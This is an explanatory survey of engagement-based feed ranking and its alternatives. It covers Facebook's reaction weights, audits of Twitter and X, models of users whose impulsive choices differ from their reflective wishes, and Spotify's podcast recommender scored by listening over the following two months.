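The invented example below compares two posts. The last column uses weights from Facebook's 2018 point system, in which a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction 5 and a significant comment 30.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of an emoji | Chance of a comment | Score with equal weights | Score with weights 1, 5 and 30 |
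|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's holiday photo | 20% | 2% | 1% | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| Political argument | 5% | 4% | 3% | 0.12 | 1.15 |

The predictions are the same in both cases, but the different weights reverse the order. If an emoji is worth five likes, the argument ranks first when a comment is worth more than 2.5 likes.

In bandit terms, the user and the available posts are the context, showing a post is the action, and the weighted total of the user's reactions is the reward. The score $s(x,a)$ is the expected reward, so the predictions and weights together form a reward model like the one in Dudík and colleagues' direct method. The feedback is partial because the system observes reactions only to the posts it shows.

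Feed ranking differs from a standard contextual bandit in several ways. A feed is an ordered list rather than a single action, and the ranking formula has no bonus for uncertainty, so any exploration has to come from elsewhere. Rankings also affect later contexts, because users follow accounts they discover in the feed and publishers write more of whatever ranks well.

A platform's real goal is usually to keep people coming back. Cunningham and colleagues explain that finding the weights that best achieve this would take many large, long experiments, so platforms can test only a few of the possible combinations. Estimates from existing logs are more precise but biased, because users who comment a lot differ from other users in ways the logs don't record.

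### How Facebook set its weights

Much of what outsiders know about Facebook's weights comes from internal documents that journalists reviewed in 2021. In the Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, Merrill and Oremus (2021) report that from 2017 the ranking algorithm treated each emoji reaction ("love", "haha", "wow", "sad" or "angry") as worth five likes. Facebook reasoned that choosing an emoji took more effort than pressing "like" and showed that the post had made a stronger impression. An employee warned that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam and clickbait.

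In January 2018 Facebook went further and reorganised the feed around "meaningful social interactions". *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes two motives. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, cited research suggesting that interacting with people was better for well-being than passively watching videos. The company was also worried about a decline in comments, likes and original posts. The point system in the example above also multiplied points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

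The change did some of what Facebook intended. The fall in comments slowed, and tests in August 2018 mostly showed more people using Facebook each day. Users also found posts shared by close contacts more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But in repeated surveys by the company's data scientists that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had declined. Cunningham and colleagues cite a similar observation by Zuckerberg, who wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what the platform allows, even when they say afterwards that they didn't like them.

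Publishers and politicians soon adapted to the new weights. Jonah Peretti, who ran the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts spread while articles on animals and self-care struggled. One BuzzFeed post about white people received 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that the algorithm had led the party to increase its share of negative posts from half to 80%. Both accounts come from people with an interest in the ranking, but Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook’s big algorithm change* (2019) describes a report by an outside tracking company, NewsWhip, which also found that the change had pushed up articles on divisive topics.

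An ordinary A/B test would miss most of this effect. Both groups of users choose from the same pool of posts, so if publishers write angrier posts in response to the new ranking, users with the old ranking see them too.

### What Facebook changed

Facebook's data scientists traced part of the problem to reshared posts. The formula raised a post's score if the algorithm predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again. In early tests, weakening this term for political and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on these problems, proposed extending the change to other subjects. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it if it significantly reduced meaningful social interactions, the measure that the ranking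 was designed to raise. In August 2021 Facebook announced wider tests that put less weight on predicted comments and shares for political posts.

Facebook also took years to change the weight of the angry emoji. In 2019 its researchers found that angry reactions were much more frequent on low-quality news, misinformation and toxic posts. Managers rejected several proposals to treat the emoji differently.

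| Date | Value of an emoji reaction |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 likes |
| 2018 | 4 likes |
| 2020 | 1.5 likes |
| September 2020 | 0 for "angry", 2 likes for "love" and "sad" |

After the last change, Facebook's data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and less disturbing or violent content. One document recorded no effect on user activity. The angry emoji could have served as a known-negative signal, like the dislike button in the image service, but for three years pressing it led Facebook to show more posts of the same kind. Zuckerberg once publicly encouraged a user to press it to show dislike, even though it had this effect.

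A counterargument in Reason is that "love" had the same five-point weight and was far more common, with 11 billion clicks a week compared with 429 million for "angry". This difference makes it unlikely that the angry emoji shaped the feed as a whole, and it may explain why removing its weight did not reduce activity. But each post's ranking depends on its own reactions, so angry clicks can still have a large effect on the posts that attract most of them. Facebook's own research found that these posts were disproportionately likely to be harmful.

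The formula also had faults unrelated to emotion. Facebook often demoted a suspect post by halving its score. An average post scored a few hundred, but scores had no upper limit and a few reached a billion, so a post with such a score could still top the feed after being halved. Until 2020, a comment consisting of a single full stop counted as much as 15 likes. Users, rather than the algorithm, hacked this reward by posting such comments to push posts up the feed.

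### The Twitter audit

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether Twitter users wanted the particular posts that its engagement ranking selected, which surveys of whole feeds can't show. They ran the test in February 2023. In April 2023, the ranking algorithm used predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including replies, retweets and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.

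The 806 participants, all adults in the United States, installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. This chronological baseline matters because a feed could contain angry tweets only because the user follows angry people. Participants then judged all the tweets in random order. For each tweet, they rated the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it. For political tweets, they also said whether the author was hostile to the other side and how the tweet made them feel about each side.

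The table gives the difference between the algorithm's tweets and the chronological ones, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Anger felt by the reader, political tweets | +0.37 |
| Hostility to the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 |
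| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

If the anger ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would mean that a tweet picked by the algorithm was angrier than a chronological one about 63% of the time. The algorithm's tweets also made readers slightly happier (+0.12), so the algorithm seems to have favoured emotional tweets more generally. GPT-4's separate ratings of the tweets' emotions and hostility were qualitatively similar.

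Engagement was still some evidence of what people wanted, since users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall. For political tweets, however, they preferred the ones Twitter would have shown without ranking. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm, so revealed and stated preferences differed.

The audit recorded immediate reactions, which may not last. Its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users as a whole. The algorithm also partly shaped the baseline, because people follow accounts it has shown them and authors learn what it promotes. That could make the measured differences too small.

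### Ranking by what users say they want

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on stated preferences. For each person, they scored the roughly 20 tweets that person had judged as 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten. This feed had less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than the engagement feed.

Most of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. The fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between the simulated feed and the engagement feed. Asking people what they want could therefore make a feed more pleasant while showing them more content that supports their side.

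Research on Facebook by Agan and colleagues, which Milli and colleagues discuss, found the opposite pattern for race and religion. Ranking by engagement increased people's exposure to their own group, and ranking by stated preferences reduced it. Perhaps people favour their own race or religion partly out of habit and would correct this on reflection, but favour their own political side deliberately.

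The simulation could choose from only about 20 tweets per person, and the engagement algorithm had picked about half of them. A larger pool might have included civil tweets from the other side that users would have welcomed. When the researchers used hostility to break ties between equally wanted tweets, the feed contained much less hostility without showing people more from their own side. That rule adds the designer's own aim to users' stated preferences.

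### Replies to posts that people oppose

An angry reply counts as engagement even if its writer objects to the whole post. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, looked for this effect in the feeds of 715 American users in September and October 2024. A language model labelled each post for 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, and the researchers compared these labels with the values users reported holding.

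People's own values correlated moderately with the values in posts from accounts they followed (average rank correlation 0.30), but negatively with the values that the algorithm amplified (−0.15). The correlation with amplified values was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, though a replication found a slightly positive correlation for Republicans (0.04).

Likes and reposts correlated with people's values at 0.22 to 0.41, but replies barely correlated with them (0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats). Yet according to code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which users argue with posts they oppose, the algorithm treats their replies as interest, and it shows them more such posts.

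The evidence for this loop is thin. The analysis of personal engagement covered 961 reactions from 149 people, and replies made up only 6.8% of engagement. The researchers say the mechanism still needs a causal test. A mismatch in values is also weaker evidence that a post is unwanted than answers to the direct question in the Twitter audit, since people may want to read about values they don't share.

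### Learning the weights from a rare signal

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, propose a way to avoid setting the weight of each reaction by hand. They treat the value of a post to a user as a latent variable $V$, which is 1 if the user values the post and 0 otherwise. The designer needs one reaction, called an anchor, whose meaning is known. On Twitter the anchor was the "See less often" button, a known-negative signal. Few people press it, but the method uses those presses to infer what much more common reactions mean.

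They applied this to millions of users' reactions to notifications that recommend tweets, not to the home feed. An example with invented numbers shows the steps:

1. Users click on 10% of the notifications that the algorithm selects and on 6% of those that Twitter sends at random. The researchers assume that users value half of the selected ones and none of the random ones. Unvalued notifications therefore get clicks 6% of the time, and valued ones must get them 14% of the time to make the average 10%. It follows that 6/(6+14), or 30%, of clicked notifications are unvalued.
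2. Users press "See less often" on 3% of the notifications they click. By assumption, all of these are unvalued, so users press the button on 3/30, or 10%, of the unvalued notifications they click.
3. When users click and then reply, they press the button only 0.5% of the time. At a rate of 10%, this means that 5% of these notifications are unvalued. A reply therefore indicates value with a probability of 95%.

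In general, for a behaviour $b$ that follows a click,

$$P(V=0\mid \text{click},b)=\frac{P(\text{press}\mid \text{click},b)}{P(\text{press}\mid \text{click},V=0)}.$$

This holds if, once we know that the user clicked and whether they valued the notification, knowing $b$ doesn't help us predict whether they will press the button.

The calculation has to treat clicked notifications separately because people often click to see what a tweet is about before they press the button. Suppose users press it only on notifications they don't value, and that they do so on 1% of all notifications and 3% of clicked ones. If half of all notifications are unvalued, the rate among unvalued ones is 2%. Applying that rate to clicked notifications would imply that 150% of them are unvalued, which is impossible. The researchers' simplest model left out this link and gave almost every behaviour a negative probability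 of value.

Their full model, which included the link, put the probability of value at 65% after a click and 93% after a reply. It also learned from combinations of behaviours. For a long session, the probability was 91% if the user had opened a notification from the phone's home screen but 64% after a click inside the app, presumably because the user was already on Twitter for other reasons. A weighted sum can't represent such differences without extra terms.

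Milli, Belli and Hardt checked whether the model's results were plausible, but did not compare them with surveys or test how ranking notifications with the model affected users. The figure for replies is hard to reconcile with what Epstein and colleagues later found in the main feed. If people who reply in anger rarely press "See less often", the model counts their replies as evidence of value. The comparison with random notifications is also rough. The researchers acknowledge that if an algorithm has learned to attract clicks with misleading notifications, the model will wrongly treat the extra clicks as evidence of value.

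### Why platforms keep using engagement

Engagement data is plentiful, and ranking by it brings people back. Cunningham and colleagues collected evidence from several platforms. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed in 2020, those users spent an average of 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over three months. People whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day. The normal feeds also used other signals, so engagement predictions don't account for the whole difference. More time on a service also doesn't show that its users are better off, since people can keep returning to something they would rather use less.

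In the 2020 experiments, a chronological feed raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, probably because the normal feeds used measures of quality as well as engagement.

Some kinds of engagement predict return visits better than others. Workshop participants generally found that the more useful reactions were those that take effort or show intent, such as bookmarking a post or writing a long comment. In 2012 YouTube stopped maximising clicks alone and began to combine them with watch time. Clicks fell at first, but more people kept using the service in the long run.

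A change that increases activity in a short test can reduce it over a longer period. Facebook removed some quality rules for a random group of users. The rules with the largest effects were those against clickbait and pages built to carry advertisements. After a month these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. Companies often decide whether to launch a change after a test of one or two weeks, which in this case would have favoured clickbait.

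### Asking users about individual posts

A platform can also survey its users, for example by asking whether a post was worth their time. Cunningham and colleagues report that five of the seven platforms at their workshop already used such surveys. Most posts never get a survey response, so the platforms train models to predict one. YouTube, for instance, has said it predicts survey responses for all its users. The platform can then add the prediction to its ranking formula as a term with its own weight.

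Engagement data overrepresents the small share of users who produce most of the likes and comments. Surveys avoid this bias because a platform can choose at random whom to ask. They can also establish what a reaction meant, which is often unclear because someone who likes a photograph of a singer at an awards ceremony may care about the singer, the ceremony or the dress.

The main weakness of surveys is how little data they provide. One platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. If the relationship is linear, a post predicted to score two standard deviations above average would actually score only 0.4 standard deviations above average. Noise in the answers probably explains part of the gap. Accuracy also varies between users and topics, so a model that predicts opinions of cat videos well may do badly on politics. The simulated feed in the Twitter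 audit avoided prediction error because it used people's actual answers.

The answers can be misleading too. People may say what they think the researcher expects, or present themselves as more serious than they are. For such reasons, economists have traditionally trusted what people do more than what they say. A user who asks for fewer celebrity posts and then reads every one may be giving in to temptation, or may have given the answer that sounded better.

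Even so, the workshop's participants agreed that adding survey predictions to a ranking can improve retention. In 2025, Milli and colleagues still described platforms' use of stated preferences as minimal and engagement as the dominant factor.

### Changing the ranking of live feeds

Researchers can now test other rankings without a platform's help. A browser extension intercepts the posts the platform sends, and a separate server reorders, removes or adds posts before the user sees them. Earlier experiments with Meta had found no effect on political attitudes from showing users chronological feeds, fewer reshares or fewer posts from like-minded sources. Piccardi and colleagues then used an extension on X to move hostile political posts down the feed for ten days. Participants' feelings towards the other party improved by 2.1 points on a 100-point scale, and Milli and colleagues note that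 liking and sharing did not fall.

Northwestern University (2026) describes a two-month experiment that compared an engagement ranking, a chronological feed and a ranking that demoted very frequent posters and toxic posts. The researchers analysed about 20 million posts and surveyed participants weekly. The third ranking reduced exposure to toxic content, and people continued to enjoy the platform.

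The largest of these experiments ran for six months around the 2024 US election. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, randomly assigned 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives. Two of the alternatives ranked posts with qualities such as curiosity and compassion higher, and one of these also ranked insults and outrage lower. The other three added news from reliable sources, posts that contradicted political stereotypes, or political posts that a language model predicted both Democrats and Republicans would value.

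With all five rankings combined, the gap between participants' feelings towards their own party and the other party shrank by about 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues put the gap's average growth over recent decades at 0.6 degrees a year, so this would reverse about two and a half years of growth. But the effect on their combined index of polarisation was only 0.03 standard deviations. It was one of three significant results among ten planned outcomes, and the researchers detected no change in well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence. Only 3,739 people answered the last survey, though the researchers found no sign that dropouts differed from those who stayed. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so the same changes might have a larger effect if platforms made them on phones too.

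Active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, so a less divisive ranking does not always reduce engagement. But participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. A company that chose its ranking by asking users how much they liked it might therefore have rejected these feeds, even though they reduced hostility between the parties.

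## A model of users who act against their own wishes

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) argues that unsatisfying feeds, often blamed on platforms putting advertising revenue ahead of their users, would remain even if a platform only wanted to make its users happy. The platform would still judge what users want by what they do. The paper compares it to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest eats the new chips too, despite having hoped the host would take the bowl away.

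### Two selves and one session

The model splits each user into two decision-makers. The impulsive self reacts only to the current item. With probability $p$ the item appeals to it, and the user goes on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability $q$. Items are worth $v$ to it on average until it has had enough, and nothing after that. Each item also takes time that would be worth $W$ to the user if spent on something else. Kleinberg and colleagues call $p$ the "moreishness" of the content and $q$ its "span".

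A session has two phases. While the reflective self wants more, the user stays whichever self is in control. The user sees the first item for certain, the second with probability $q$, the third with probability $q^2$ and so on, which adds up to $1/(1-q)$ items on average. Once the reflective self has had enough, only the impulsive self can prolong the session. It adds one item with probability $p$, a second with probability $p^2$ and so on, or $p/(1-p)$ items on average. The expected session length is therefore

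$$\mathbb{E}[T]=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Only the items in the first phase bring any value, but all of them take time, so the user's expected utility is

$$\mathbb{E}[S]=\frac{v}{1-q}-W\left(\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}\right).$$

Kleinberg and colleagues write this expression in the equivalent form $(v-W)/(1-q)-pW/(1-p)$. The reflective self also decides whether to visit at all. If the expected utility is negative, the user stays away and both quantities are zero.

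The table uses $v=2$ and $W=1$.

| $p$ | $q$ | Items per session | Unwanted items | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 (if the user came) | 9 | −4, so the user quits |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 11 | 1 | 9 |

Starting from the first row, a platform can lengthen sessions by raising $p$ to 0.8, which cuts utility from 4 to 1, or by raising $q$ to 0.9, which increases utility from 4 to 9. Both changes look like improvements to a platform that measures only session length.

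In bandit terms, the platform's action is its choice of content, session length is the reward it observes, and utility is the latent reward. Suppose an algorithm can change only $p$, with $q$ fixed at 0.8. Sessions are longest when $p$ is 5/6, where they last ten items and the user's utility is zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that utility is always zero at peak engagement when only moreishness varies. If $p$ rises just past that point, the user stops coming, so the platform sees engagement climb steadily and then disappear. This is one possible explanation for why some heavy users suddenly delete their accounts.

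More detailed records of session length would not help, because swapping $p$ and $q$ leaves the whole distribution of session lengths unchanged, including its mean $\mathbb{E}[T]$. Suppose items on two services are worth 3 on average. Service A has $q=0.8$ and $p=0.6$, and service B has $q=0.6$ and $p=0.8$. Sessions last 6.5 items on average on both, but utility is 8.5 on A and 1 on B.

The prediction that users quit depends on the strong assumption that they correctly judge what an average visit is worth to them. Someone who underestimates how moreish the content is might keep visiting at a utility of −4, and engagement would continue to rise. The model also leaves out habits, which can make people want more of what they have already consumed. The argument is theoretical, and Kleinberg and colleagues do not estimate $p$ or $q$ for any real service.

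### When engagement is a good proxy

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging content can be worse for users than the best available content only if it is more moreish, or if it has a longer span but less value per item. The second case can occur even when users have no impulsive self. For example, a short instructional video series might have $v=3$ and $q=0.5$, and a padded one $v=1.2$ and $q=0.9$, with $p=0$ for both. Viewers would watch two videos of the short series and ten of the padded one, but get a utility of 4 from the short series and 2 from the padded one.

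If no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value, maximising engagement is close to the best a platform can do. Suppose $p$ never exceeds $\alpha$ and the average value always lies within $\beta$ of some number $v_0$. The utility that users lose is then at most

$$2\beta\,\mathbb{E}[T^*]+\frac{\alpha(v_0+\beta)}{1-\alpha},$$

where $\mathbb{E}[T^*]$ is the session length with the content that is best for them. With $v_0=2$, $\alpha=\beta=0.1$ and sessions of ten items, the loss is at most 2.2, out of a utility of about 10. If $\alpha$ is 0.8, the bound rises to 10.4 and guarantees almost nothing.

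Removing all moreish content would also be a mistake, because it is often more enjoyable. Suppose $q$ is 0.8, $W$ is 1 and the value of an item rises with its moreishness, so that $v=2+p$. Utility then increases from 5 at $p=0$ to about 6.5 at $p=0.55$, before falling to zero at about $p=0.91$. Engagement is a good guide to utility only up to the peak.

### What a little extra data can reveal

Because survey answers are scarce, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using them to find out how far to trust engagement, which can then still guide the everyday choices. For example, a platform could ask people how satisfied they were after sessions of different lengths. The model predicts these average utilities for the two services above:

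| Items in the session | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 4.6 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 12.8 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 31.2 | −8.2 |

On service A, longer sessions are better for the user. On service B, satisfaction rises slightly as sessions get longer and then falls. Kleinberg and colleagues associate this second pattern with content that is valuable but also very moreish. Real survey results would be harder to interpret because users differ. People who get more out of a service may also stay longer, so satisfaction could rise with session length across the population even if everyone stays longer than they would like.

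A platform could also ask people how long they want to spend and compare their answers with how long they actually spend. If they want five items and consume nine, the four extra items imply that $p$ is 0.8. This gap is useful for diagnosis but would make a poor target, because it is zero for anyone who has left, and because in the example where $v=2+p$, the best content still leads to about one unwanted item per session.

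The platform can also learn from the number of visitors, which it already has. Suppose $W$ varies from person to person, evenly spread between 0.5 and 2. With $v=2$ and $q=0.8$, raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.8 lengthens visitors' sessions from 6 items to 9, but the share of people who visit drops from 78% to 41%. Raising $q$ to 0.9 instead lengthens sessions to 11 items and increases the share to 88%. This is a reason to reward return visits as well as time spent.

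Design changes can help reveal how moreish content is. In the model, a break reminder is an item with no moreishness and little value that does not use up the user's interest. Suppose a reminder replaces one item in ten, is worth nothing and takes as long as any other item. With $v=2$, $W=1$ and $q=0.8$, utility rises from 1 to 1.9 if the content's moreishness is 0.8, but falls from 4.9 to 4.3 if it is 0.1. If many people leave at the reminder, the content is probably moreish. Autoplay has the opposite effect because it makes the reflective self less likely to regain control. If autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

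The number of recommendations on the screen matters for a similar reason. If each thumbnail has a 10% chance of triggering the impulsive self, a screen of ten has a 65% chance. But more options also give the reflective self a better choice, so the best number depends on the content. In the cases Kleinberg and colleagues computed, maximising engagement usually meant showing more options than was best for the user, although they also found an exception.

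### Ratings and deliberate signals

In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) use ratings to separate an item's lasting value, which they call enrichment, from its immediate appeal, or temptation. They assume that both affect what people choose and how they rate it, but that enrichment counts for more in ratings than in choices. Suppose a user gives enrichment a weight of 25% when choosing and 75% when rating, with the rest going to temptation. A documentary with an enrichment of 8 and a temptation of 2 then gets a choice score of 3.5 and a rating of 6.5. A gossip programme with an enrichment of 2 and a temptation of 8 gets a choice score of 6.5 and a rating of 3.5. A platform that knew the weights could calculate both qualities from the two scores, but in practice it has to estimate the weights too.

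People may not choose the most enriching item when it is recommended. One of the researchers once rented the nearly four-hour film *Lawrence of Arabia* and returned the disc unwatched four months later. The researchers' algorithm therefore considers what the user would do otherwise. It may suggest an entertaining science programme to someone who would otherwise gamble online, and something less tempting to a student who ought to be revising for an exam.

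In simulations with 1,000 users and 250 items, this algorithm produced more enrichment than four simpler ones, including recommenders based only on clicks or only on ratings. It also did best in a test with real film ratings from MovieLens. But MovieLens doesn't record which films people were offered and chose, so Anwar and colleagues simulated the clicks. They also assumed that the ratings reflected only enrichment. The test therefore can't show whether real ratings and clicks differ in the way the method requires.

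Users can also try to correct the algorithm themselves. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user whose reflective self decides whether to open an item and whose impulsive self decides how long to stay. If tempting videos hold this user for 20 minutes and useful ones for 5, an algorithm that maximises viewing time will favour the useful ones only if the user opens fewer than a quarter of the tempting ones. Refusing the rest means giving up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later. In the model, only users who look far enough ahead find this worthwhile, and the others end up following the algorithm's goal. Steering becomes much easier with a button that takes a click and has no benefit except to signal disinterest, because users can then express disinterest without leaving.

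### When people choose well but the log records too little

Engagement can also mislead when users have no inner conflict. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models users who always pick the option that is best for them, but the platform records only whether they picked something, not how much they gained.

The platform shows two items at a time, and the user takes one or neither. Popular items are worth 1 on average to everyone. Niche items are worth $(1-f)/f$ to a small share $f$ of users and −1 to the rest. If $f$ is 1%, one user in a hundred values them at 99. Random variation from item to item affects every choice.

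A user offered two popular items takes one 84% of the time. Replacing one of those items with a niche item can raise this rate to at most 100% for niche fans, however much they enjoy it, and lowers it to 76% for everyone else. If niche fans are rare enough, a platform therefore maximises engagement by never showing niche items, so it never learns which users would have loved them.

Besbes and colleagues propose exploration as a remedy. Their algorithm, PEAR, starts by showing one popular and one niche item, and updates the probability that the user is a niche fan after each choice. It switches to two popular items when this probability falls below its starting value. When fans are very rare, a single refusal of the niche item is enough to trigger the switch, so about 91% of users who are not fans see only one mixed pair.

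The table compares PEAR with showing only popular items, in the limit where niche fans become very rare. The first column gives the weight of each round relative to the one before, so higher values mean a more patient platform.

| Weight of the next round | Change in engagement | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

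The gain in utility depends heavily on how the model defines niche items. In the model, fans value these items more as fans become rarer, so their contribution to average utility never shrinks. Almost all of the gain goes to a tiny minority, and everyone else loses a little. Besbes and colleagues also simulated less extreme cases, using an algorithm that starts with no information about how much users value each type of item. It shows mixed pairs for a fixed number of rounds, then only the type that the user chose more often. When few users valued niche items, this algorithm still produced a large gain in utility with very little loss of engagement.

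This remedy wouldn't protect the users in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. If the niche items were moreish instead of valuable, people would choose them more often during the trial, and the algorithm would then show them nothing else. Besbes and colleagues leave inconsistent preferences to future work.

### Which self counts

Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's "actual" preferences and the impulsive self as an obstacle to them. Their main argument is that people regret their impulsive choices. In their poster on the model, a guest wants chips in the moment but later wishes they had eaten fewer. They also cite experiments in which researchers induced people to give up social media, and those people seemed no less happy, and in some cases happier. This evidence doesn't rely on what people say about their past choices, but it concerns social media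 as a whole, so it can't show which items a person would have been better off without.

Behavioural economists who find that people choose inconsistently often treat the inconsistencies as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen with correct reasoning. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) objects that this "purification" assumes a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The two-selves model fits that description closely, since its reflective self calculates expected utility and its impulsive self only interferes.

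The formula for utility leaves out the impulsive self's enjoyment, and this choice affects the model's conclusions. In the first example, raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.8 increased the number of unwanted items from one to four and cut utility from 4 to 1. If the formula added 0.5 for the pleasure of each unwanted item, utility would fall only from 4.5 to 3. If it added 1, utility would be 5 in both cases, and if it added more than 1, the longer session would be better for the user.

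*The econ within or the econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. One can say that someone's preferences don't fit together without assuming a hidden rational agent. But a user who wants to stop after five videos and also wants a sixth could become consistent by giving up either wish, so consistency alone doesn't favour the reflective self.

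Another approach is to ask what people would choose under better conditions. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) defines "considered preferences" as the choices people would make with adequate information, more options and enough self-control. The first two conditions are fairly neutral between the selves, but the third already favors the reflective self.

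Anwar and colleagues say that enrichment in their model can stand for stated preferences, long-term benefits or anything else that users truly want to maximise. Their algorithm still relies on the assumption that ratings are better evidence of enrichment than choices are. They cite a study of a DVD rental service whose customers watched films in a different order from the one in which they had requested them. The mismatch shows that the two kinds of evidence conflict, but not whether a customer who kept putting off a serious film was giving in to temptation or had never much wanted to see it.

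## Podcast recommendations judged by long-term listening

The two-selves model gives a reason to reward return visits as well as time spent. Spotify has built a podcast recommender on a related idea. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2023) describes the system, which scores a recommendation by how often the listener comes back to the show over the next two months. People often don't stick with the shows they are most likely to try, so this reward leads to different recommendations than a reward for clicks would.

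### Counting the days people return

In bandit terms, the listener is the context and the recommended show is the action. The reward is the number of days on which the listener plays the show, starting with the first listen and continuing for 59 more days. Someone who never starts the show earns the system nothing. The expected reward is therefore

$$\text{score}=P(\text{first listen})\times(1+\text{expected return days}).$$

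Maystre and colleagues call the first factor "clickiness" and the expected number of return days "stickiness". Suppose a listener has a 10% chance of trying show A and would then return to it on two days, and a 6% chance of trying show B and would then return to it on seven. B has the higher score, 0.48 compared with 0.30, even though the listener is less likely to try it.

Spotify already had a neural network that predicted first listens. To predict return days, the researchers used an existing list of numbers $u$ that summarises each listener's taste, and fitted a matching list $\theta_a$ for each show $a$ by least squares:

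$$\theta_a=\arg\min_\theta\sum_i(\theta^\top u_i-R_i)^2.$$

Here $R_i$ is the number of days on which listener $i$ returned. The sum covers listeners who discovered the show more than 60 days earlier, through a recommendation, a search or some other part of the app.

A more complete reward would count everything a person listens to, or whether they still subscribe after 60 days. But one recommendation has a tiny effect on these outcomes, which vary a lot for other reasons, so its effect is hard to measure. In illustrative offline experiments by Maystre and colleagues, modelling returns to the recommended show reduced the data needed by a factor of up to 120,000. But they assume that a recommendation affects only the show it promotes, so the reward ignores any other listening that the show displaces and any annoyance from a bad suggestion.

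The full formula also subtracts what would have happened without the recommendation. This matters for familiar shows, because a daily listener will probably play the next episode anyway. The correction is small for new shows. When Spotify chose a show for some users but didn't display the recommendation, those users were about a tenth as likely to discover the show as users who saw it.

### Two live tests

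The first test used a banner at the top of the app's home screen. In each of 12 markets, editors picked between 3 and 74 shows made exclusively for Spotify, and each user received one recommendation during the week of the test. The researchers then followed users for 60 days. The second test ran for nine weeks and reordered a row of suggestions called "Shows you might like", which drew on tens of thousands of podcasts. The table compares the new ranking with one based only on the chance of a first listen.

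| Test | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Banner | Minutes spent on the recommended show in 60 days | +81% |
| Banner | Days on which users played the recommended show | +32% |
| Row of shows | Minutes spent on all podcasts in week 8 | +1.7% |
| Row of shows | Minutes spent on newly discovered podcasts in six weeks | +6.2% |
| Row of shows | Users with a lasting discovery | +5.4% |

Fewer people started the show on the banner under the new ranking, but those who did listened much more. The median also rose by more than 80%, so a few heavy listeners don't explain the increase. The banner figures leave out the 37% of users for whom every version of the ranking would have chosen the same show.

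The 81% covers only the recommended show. The second test gives a better idea of the effect on overall listening, and 1.7% is a considerable change from reordering a single row. The test also shows that the new discoveries did not simply replace other podcasts, although they may have replaced music. A "lasting discovery" meant a show that the user played on at least three days and for at least two hours in total. The effect on listening took many weeks to develop, so a test of a week or two would have underestimated it.

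### A reliable reward that arrives late

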